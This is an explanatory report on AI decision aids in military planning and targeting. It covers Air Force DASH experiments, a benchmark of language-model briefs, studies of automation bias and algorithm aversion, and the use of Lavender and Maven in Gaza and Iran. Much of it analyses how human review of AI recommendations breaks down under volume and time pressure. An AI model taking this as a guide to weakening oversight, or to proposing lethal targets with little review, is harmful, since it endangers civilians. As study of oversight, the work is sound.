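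*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the Department of War's official account of DASH-2, reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. About 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 per cent.

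Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the experiments, was more cautious when he spoke to reporters that September. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and AI wrote ten in about eight seconds, but the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to account for such factors.

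Claude's account and the press release can both be right. If people and software each get 30 per cent of their plans wrong, they are equally accurate. But a staff that writes three plans then produces about one bad plan, while a tool that writes 300 produces 90.

The size of the speed-up depends on what one counts. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team, put it at 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Claude's timings imply a speed-up of 120 times for a set of plans, or 400 times per plan.

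DASH-3 was the most ambitious of the three. American, Canadian and British personnel and the AI tools worked on problems such as planning a strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. According to Ohlund, in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, and the organisers saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant AI output). People typically needed 19 minutes to plan, and only 48 per cent of their plans met the standard. In its published accounts, the Air Force doesn't define "viable and tactically valid", give the number of plans behind the percentages, or say whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

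The comparison is between the best tool and typical human performance, and the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores. Picking the best of several results also tends to overstate that tool's accuracy. If seven equally good tools each had an 85 per cent chance of getting a plan right, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 93 per cent by luck alone. This effect is too small to explain the gap between 97 and 48 per cent, but it is a reason to expect a lower score if the Air Force tests the same tool again.

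Ohlund gave more reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, but the company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the text for its software beforehand. None of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

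DASH-3 also can't show whether the tools had overcome the weather problem from DASH-2. The simulation didn't fully include weather, so staff introduced some effects by hand, such as a closed airfield.

Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that a force can carry out. If software did all 13, with a 97 per cent chance of getting each one right, and any error spoiled the plan, only 67 per cent of plans would be sound (0.97¹³). This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. The Air Force took a step in this direction in May 2026 by linking three tools from different companies, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). One identified objects, one matched them with suitable weapons or other assets, and one wrote the plans.

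### The time it takes to check a plan

The DASH-2 times leave out checking. If the staff must check all ten AI plans and each check takes t minutes, AI saves time only if

8 seconds + 10t < 16 minutes,

which means that t must be under about 1.6 minutes. If they check only three plans, they can spend up to 5.3 minutes on each.

| What the staff check | Longest check that still saves time |
|---|---|
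| All ten AI plans | 1.6 minutes |
| All ten AI plans, compared with writing and checking three of their own | 2.3 minutes |
| Three AI plans | 5.3 minutes |

In the first and third rows, the staff's own plans are assumed to need no check, which is generous given the 48 per cent in DASH-3. If a second officer would have checked those three plans anyway, the limit for ten AI plans rises to 2.3 minutes per plan. If the staff check three AI plans instead of three of their own, they save nearly all 16 minutes, however long each check takes.

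They could also stop at the first sound plan. If 70 per cent of the plans are sound, that takes 1.4 checks on average, so using AI would take less than the 16 minutes even if each check took 11 minutes. But the commander would then have one option instead of three. The average also holds only if the plans fail for different reasons, and in the cloud example a reviewer might reject all ten.

Checking 6,000 solutions at 1.6 minutes each would take 160 hours. A battle manager with 20 problems an hour has three minutes for each, enough to check the top suggestion and perhaps one other. The ranking therefore largely determines which plan is chosen, and the battle manager can't tell from checking that plan whether a better one was ranked 40th.

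Subtle errors also take expertise to find. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that DASH-2 had made him consider satellites and ships where he would normally have thought of aircraft, but he said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. He is therefore least able to spot errors in the suggestions that are most useful to him, the ones he wouldn't have thought of himself.

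Some users may accept plans without much checking. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a DASH-3 participant, said she was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools because some of their output was "about 80% solutions", a good foundation to build on. Her trust is reasonable if she finds and fixes the other 20 per cent. The Air Force's accounts describe growing trust but don't report how often anyone approved a flawed plan, so we can't tell from them whether the trust was justified.

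Chat interfaces may lead people to trust software too much. Probasco and colleagues worry about products that let an officer identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, request plans and send commands to a drone in one conversation. The friendly language encourages people to think of the software as a companion and to use it for tasks it hasn't been tested on.

### How a language model shortens reports

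Summarising is one of the most obvious military uses for language models, and Johansson and Riihonen (2025) conclude in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* that it directly supports many applications. The software typically splits the reports into passages and may first search for those that seem relevant to the commander's question. The model then writes a summary, one word or part of a word at a time, based on the passages it receives and the patterns it learned in training. If the text is too long for one pass, the model may summarise each part and then summarise the summaries.

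The search may miss a report that uses an unexpected name for a village. The model may drop a detail to save space, count two reports of one convoy as two convoys, or add a plausible fact that appears in none of the reports. It may also turn "possible radar near the bridge, unconfirmed" into "radar near the bridge". Dropping the word "possible" can be as dangerous as adding it, which the drone's pilot did in the Uruzgan strike.

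*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested 20 language models on a similar task. Each model received ten to twelve fictional documents about a crisis, including orders, intelligence reports and legal annexes, and had to write a brief of up to 3,000 words that defined the problem for a commander. Some reports were unconfirmed, and some figures contradicted each other. Another AI model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that planning experts wrote for the ten crises.

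The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main test, models met 58 per cent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when they had to combine facts, and 33 per cent when they had to infer something that no document stated. They did especially badly at identifying what the commander still needed to find out, meeting 31 per cent of those requirements.

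At least 60 per cent of the failures were omissions, and under 2 per cent were incorrect or unsupported statements. In one case, a document listed seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". The experts also listed specific mistakes to avoid, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and the models made about four of these per brief.

This makes a summary hard to check. An officer can test a false statement by looking up its source, but can find an omission only by reading the documents, which uses up the time the summary saved. At about six characters per word, the document sets ran from roughly 6,000 to 40,000 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need 25 minutes for the shortest set and nearly three hours for the longest, compared with about 13 minutes for a full-length brief.

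The word limit caused some of the omissions, since the models' scores rose when the researchers removed it. But longer briefs give the commander more to read. Giving the models more computation for reasoning had little effect.

The 62 per cent doesn't show that AI does worse than human planners, because none wrote briefs for comparison. The grades are also debatable. When four planners graded a sample, their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the AI grader agreed with them about as well as they did with each other. Three of the four named researchers work for Scale AI, which sells a chatbot for military use and so has an interest in how people measure such products. The company has released the documents, briefs and grades, so others can check the work.

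### The case that AI relieves overload

The best argument for these tools is that overloaded people also make bad plans and leave things out. In DASH-3, the staff and the AI tools received the same briefing, but the staff forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, and more than half of their plans failed the test. A reviewer would have to catch about five bad plans in every ten from the staff, compared with an average of 0.3 in every ten from the best tool. Even a much weaker tool could have improved on the staff's results.

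A human planning team needs a week or more to write a brief like those in *MA-Bench*. A commander who must decide tomorrow can't wait that long, so the realistic alternative to an incomplete AI brief may be a hurried human one, or none. An AI tool may also give people more time for the judgements they make best. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager in the May 2026 experiment, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with AI.

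Planning aids don't have to make officers less inventive either. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes a US Army experiment with an older generation of software, in which one team of eight officers planned by hand and another used the software. The researchers found no sign that the software led to formulaic plans, and thought it might encourage unusual ones because officers could explore more options. The experiment had only one team per method, so the result is weak evidence.

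AI can probably reduce the work of drafting, but someone still has to check the drafts. If a tool is right 97 per cent of the time, about one plan in 33 will be bad, and people are poor at spotting rare errors.

A better test would randomly assign staffs to work with or without AI, on familiar problems and with realistic data. It would measure the time from the first report to an approved plan, including time spent checking. The researchers would hide known errors in some plans and summaries and count how many the staffs missed. Judges who didn't know which plans came from AI would score the approved versions, and the researchers would publish the results for every tool. They would also run the test over full shifts, since fatigue makes people check less.

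The Air Force already has some of what this would take. It compares performance with and without AI, and its researchers collected data on workload in DASH-2. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that, after another DASH in July 2026, Air Force scientist Elizabeth Frost said a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's cognitive resources. The release gives no figures for workload or the validity of the plans.

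## When people follow or reject a machine's advice

Trust in a machine is a problem only when the machine isn't reliable enough to justify it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), by Georgetown University researcher Lauren Kahn, gives an example of justified trust. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle of climb more reliably than even an elite pilot, and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

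Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for instance by approving a strike on a bus that software has labelled a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm, for instance by overlooking a real launcher. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement. It may be as deadly as automation bias, for instance when an officer dismisses a true missile warning.

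Whether a person should follow a machine's advice depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose an officer can tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones 70 per cent of the time, a machine can do so 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the machine is right in 79 per cent of cases (0.27/0.34), so the officer should usually follow its advice. If the machine is accurate only 50 per cent of the time, it is right in only 30 per cent of their disagreements, and the officer should ignore it. In practice, the officer rarely knows how accurate the machine is.

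### Why reliance grows

Time pressure probably makes people rely more on a machine, because accepting its answer takes seconds, while checking it may take minutes. People probably also rely more on a machine when its output is hard to check, like the single recommendation in the ICRC's tank example.

People also become less watchful when a system has been highly accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who checks 100 items and finds nothing wrong has little reason to check the next one as carefully.

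A more accurate system can still be better overall, even if it makes reviewers less watchful. Suppose a system gets 50 items in 1,000 wrong and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, so ten get through. A better system gets only five wrong, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches 20 per cent, so four get through. The danger comes if conditions change. If new enemy camouflage pushes the better system back to 50 errors and the reviewer still catches only 20 per cent, 40 get through.

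Air-traffic control provides some evidence on errors of omission. In a 2005 simulation, experienced controllers had a device that warned of possible collisions several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end of the session, considerably fewer of them noticed a possible collision than when controllers did the job by hand.

### A test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults for errors of commission, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times with no time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right.

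In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and the pictures hid some of the aircraft's features. They received no advice in about one round in nine. In the others, after answering, they received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training.

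People changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

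Other results fit the expected causes of reliance. People changed their answers three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice. They followed a human more than an AI when both were said to be extensively tested, but the AI more than the human when both were said to be still in training.

However, some changed answers may have been corrections. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time. The curve shows how much people relied on AI, but not how often it misled them. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, so they had little to lose by following advice. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can stand in for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft, but this low score suggests that trained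 personnel might behave differently.

### The West Point comparison

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of their practice answers right, compared with 52 per cent for the public.

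The main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right, where nobody could make this mistake. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and background and beliefs about AI.

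The second pair is about twice the first because roughly half the advice was wrong. The adjustment makes little difference. Twenty errors in about 258 trials is 7.8 per cent, and 143 in about 796 is 18.0 per cent.

Even the second pair includes people whose first answer was already wrong, so the AI could not mislead them. If participants' first answers were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice changed about 10 per cent of the cadets' right answers and 35 per cent of the public's.

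| Share of trials in which people switched to a wrong answer | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Only trials with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only trials with wrong advice and a right first answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The cadets' better performance could be due to military training, knowledge of AI or skill at the task. Knowledge of AI has the least support, because it did not predict errors once the researchers had separated cadets from the public. The researchers also accounted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill, so differences in skill may still explain some of the gap.

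The cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when told it had not (4.6 per cent). The matched members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Asking how well a system has been tested is a good habit, although in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other.

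#### What the aversion figures count

The paper reports almost the same rate of algorithm aversion in both groups, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These rates seem to include many people who already agreed with the AI. The public received right advice in about 796 of the easier trials, and the researchers counted 718 of these, or 90 per cent, as aversion. If all 718 were real rejections, the public's first answers would have been wrong in at least 90 per cent of these trials, far worse than guessing. The researchers also counted 229 of the cadets' roughly 258 such trials, or 89 per cent, as aversion, although the cadets got most of their practice answers right.

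This is probably because the researchers counted everyone who did not change their answer as having rejected the advice, even those who were right from the start. If so, the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that people rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. They also don't show that the two groups were equally averse.

We can't tell from the published counts how averse the public and the cadets were to the AI's advice. About 78 answers from the public and 29 from cadets changed from wrong to right. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, the public rejected about 80 per cent of the correct advice they received when their first answer was wrong, and the cadets rejected about half. But if 65 per cent of the public's first answers and 60 per cent of the cadets' were right, both groups rejected 72 per cent of such advice. Kahn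 and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The experiment has other limits. The cadets were students, not commanders, and only 45 per cent of those invited took part. The two surveys were three years apart, and many people first used an AI chatbot in that time. Nobody was tired, in danger or responsible for an actual attack. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because a round without advice ended after the first answer.

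### Random advice about simulated drone strikes

People may follow AI advice much more readily when they have nothing to check it against. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a robot that gave random advice.

Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before choosing whether to fire a missile. There were 12 trials. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot said that it could be wrong. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

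| | Experiment 1, laboratory | Experiment 2, online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision on whether to fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed with participants, their accuracy fell by 18 percentage points in the first experiment and by 24 in the second, where it ended up worse than chance. Their accuracy would not have changed if they had ignored the robot. The robot disagreed in only half the trials, so the loss across all trials was probably about half as large.

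When the robot agreed with people, they almost always kept their answer, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The robot agreed at random, so its agreement was no evidence that they were right. A commander who treats an officer's confidence as extra evidence could therefore be counting the machine's advice twice.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants changed their identification in 68 per cent of disagreements with a humanlike robot, 69 per cent with a talking machine and 65 per cent with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box. The friendly language that worries Probasco and colleagues may encourage people to trust software, but participants in this experiment often changed their answers even when the machine used only a plain text box.

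In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If those ratings had been accurate, deferring to the robot would often have been sensible. Their mistake was to assume that an unfamiliar machine was good at the task. Those who changed their minds had also been less sure of their first answer (about 50 on the confidence scale) than those who didn't (about 66).

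Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble military target identification, and they call for tests with military personnel. Participants had to rely on a fading memory, with no second image or map to consult. The study is therefore better evidence about reviewers who can't check a machine's answer than about those who can.

### Soldiers who preferred human advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found the opposite tendency. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

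Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that more detailed information closed this gap. He and his colleagues found no automation bias, and he criticises legal scholars for assuming that officers will approve whatever AI recommends. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result is strong evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's advice to a person's, but it doesn't rule out that they trust both too much. Suppose half the strikes proposed by officers and half of those proposed by AI deserve approval, but soldiers approve 80 per cent of the officers' strikes and 70 per cent of the AI's. They trust the AI less but still approve too many of its strikes. Extra detail improves decisions only if it helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones.

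A smaller study found no difference between human and machine advice. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then faced a dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Sacrificing the civilians would cause fewer deaths in total.

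When advised to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again. The cadets were easy to sway, but the robot swayed them no more than a person did. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the study measures how advice influenced the cadets, not whether it led them into error.

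In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges for *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). He used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a technology at once to measure how much each one matters. Officers trusted AI more in strategic decisions when its purpose was non-lethal, it was more precise, people kept some control and there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the chance of success.

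In *Trust but verify*, published by the Modern War Institute, Lushenko had earlier described an experiment that varied nine features of battlefield AI, including how forces would use it and who would oversee it. Service members generally doubted the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal power, according to the Brookings version of the article (Lushenko, 2024).

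Lushenko argues that his results contradict the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. His results show that officers have reservations, but what people say about trust may not match what they do. In one aviation experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine shut it off. The same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the engine's power to idle.

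The studies conflict less than they appear to. Holbrook's participants could check the robot's advice only against their memories, while the West Point cadets could still see most of the aircraft. A reviewer who gets only a label from a targeting system is more like Holbrook's participants, and one with clear imagery and time to study it is more like the cadets.

The consequences of rejecting a machine's advice also differ between settings. In air defence, holding fire may get one's own side killed. In the Israeli study, a soldier who rejected the software's recommendation was declining to kill someone, so apparent distrust of AI may partly be caution about killing. Similarly, Holbrook and colleagues found that people who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies.

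### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down only about seven minutes after take-off.

Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, found more narrowly that the system's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian transponder code. The crew still had to work out from this what the aircraft was, and some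 of them reported that it was descending towards the ship.

One operator had also reported a military transponder code associated with F-14s. His equipment was still set to pick up signals from Bandar Abbas, so the code probably came from another aircraft there. Fogarty concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis.

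The ship's crew disregarded correct data, but it isn't clear that they distrusted the computer. They believed the equipment when it seemed to confirm an attack but misread it when it didn't. In this they were more like the drone crew in Uruzgan, whose expectations shaped what they passed on, than like an officer who rejects advice because it comes from a machine. A more accurate system would not have helped much, since the ship already had the correct altitude.

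### The Patriot shootdowns in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures. They write that the failures began with errors by an automated decision aid, and that organisations made them more likely by defaulting to automated settings.

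The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the first accident supports this account. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado did not reply to the system's electronic check for friendly aircraft, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and believed they were under attack. The inquiry board concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

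The crew had little to check the classification against, so automation bias may not fully explain what they did. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software.

That trust was riskier because enemy missile attacks were rare compared with coalition flights. The board counted nine enemy ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the system mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms along with nine correct warnings, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. An operator who had trained mainly on simulated attacks would have had little reason to expect this.

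Kahn and colleagues distinguish between a person who trusts a machine too much and an organisation whose procedures require that trust. In the second case, a well-trained operator who follows the rules can still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

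## High-volume targeting in Gaza and Iran

The Israeli military says it attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the 2026 campaign against Iran reached 13,000 targets within a month. Both figures work out to about 430 targets a day, and the attackers in both wars used AI to help prepare the targets. Reviewers in these wars faced large volumes, short deadlines and software they were inclined to trust all at once, whereas the experiments on fatigue, false alarms and automated advice mostly tested one strain at a time.

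Neither government has published records of who reviewed each target and for how long. Most of what outsiders know comes from officers and officials who spoke anonymously.

### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military used a system called Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures to attack, and another called Lavender to mark people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the military, said its new targeting machine produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas intelligence staff had previously found about 50 a year.

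Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender drew on surveillance data about most of Gaza's residents. It learned what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had in common, then scored other people from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched. Early in the war it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the data behind each name.

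One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. The main check was whether the target was a man. This would catch a woman marked by mistake, but it would miss a policeman, a fighter's cousin or a man using a phone that had once belonged to a fighter.

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people should not have been on the list. Checking every name for 20 seconds takes about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour shifts for one officer. At 15 minutes per name, the checks take 9,250 hours, which a staff of 20 working the same shifts could finish in about 39 days. So if the officers' account is right, they approved names in 20 seconds because commanders wanted the targets sooner, not just because the list was long.

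The Israeli military denied this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, cite later reporting as evidence against the 20-second account.

The two sides may disagree partly because they are describing different steps. The officer described approving a name, but a strike also requires a location, a weapon and an estimate of civilian deaths. A rule that requires an independent examination may also allow a very short one. The experiment in which Israeli soldiers were warier of software than of human officers is some evidence against automatic approval, but those soldiers did not have to work through a list of thousands. Unless the military releases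 review times or error rates, outsiders cannot tell how typical the officer was.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017. Google, an early partner, pulled out after more than 3,000 of its employees protested, and Palantir took over. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) distinguishes two parts of the project. One is the computer vision algorithms that contractors trained on drone video and other images to detect people, vehicles and objects. The other is the Maven Smart System, which displays these detections together with other information.

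The system combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. The inputs include satellite images, drone footage and intercepted communications, according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson compares the result to "Google Earth for war", a map covered in white dots, each with its coordinates, its elevation, what is there and whether it is friendly.

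A user can plan a strike on that map by clicking, dragging and dropping. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Maven can also suggest targets, help rank them, and calculate the fuel and munitions for each. His sources describe Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, as a tool inside Maven that scans and summarises documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a much larger role, reporting that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. The military has not clarified which role Claude had.

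Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's algorithms identified objects such as tanks correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. But correct detection doesn't guarantee a correct strike. Shabibi describes a 2019 raid by US special forces on the compound of the Islamic State's leader in the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. The attack killed two of them and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim.

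The algorithm correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander couldn't tell from the detection who was inside. Shabibi also examined Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. The comparison can't show that Maven caused more harm either, because which strikes it supported is still secret.

The Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, a status meant to secure long-term funding. The system supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), which cites Reuters.

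### Twenty people for the work of 2,000

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people using it can do what once took 2,000. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American press reports, says that in the war with Iran about 20 people did in hours what had once taken 2,000 analysts weeks. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University made a similar comparison before that war, reporting in 2024 that a cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven in exercises to match the output of the 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

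If 2,000 people spend ten hours preparing 1,000 targets, each target gets 20 hours of human work. If 20 people do it in the same ten hours, each target gets 12 minutes. The larger group would spend some of its time on tasks like copying coordinates between systems, which software can take over without loss. But its members would also spend time reading each other's work, and comparing output alone doesn't show how much of that reading has disappeared.

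In an interview that Democracy Now! replayed, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the war with Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Working twelve hours a day without a day off, that person would have spent an average of about five minutes on each target.

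The two claims are hard to reconcile because one puts the number of people doing the earlier work at 2,000 and the other at no more than 100. They probably count different tasks. Sankar works for the company that sells the system. Both claims support the view that Maven greatly increased the number of targets per person, but neither includes a figure for how many of those targets were wrong.

### The pace of the strikes on Iran

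NDTV counted about 900 US strikes in the first 12 hours of the war. The number of targets passed 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times, and 2,000 by the sixth day, according to NDTV. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, put the total at more than 6,000 by the third week, Money.bg reported. The Trump administration put it at 11,000 by day 32.

According to NDTV, US forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and about 200 a day from the second to the sixth. The Decoder mentions a higher count of over 3,000 in the first days. If that count is right and covers the same six days, the later rate was still only about 400 a day. Reviewers therefore had to clear the largest batch before the war began.

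There was a military reason for this. Officials told Bloomberg that planners had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond. People, boats and missiles can be moved out of a building before it is struck. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said the opening strikes were twice the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" attack on Iraq.

### How a school stayed on the target list

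On that first day, 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

Satellite images showed the school and the base as one compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News. The Los Angeles Times dates the completed work to 2017 and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that the school also appeared in public Iranian business listings.

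According to Bloomberg's sources, an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that had no link to the main target database. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* cites a US official who said the analyst had identified the building as a school. In both accounts, the people who prepared targets never learned what the analyst had found. Their database, the Modernized Integrated Database, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder.

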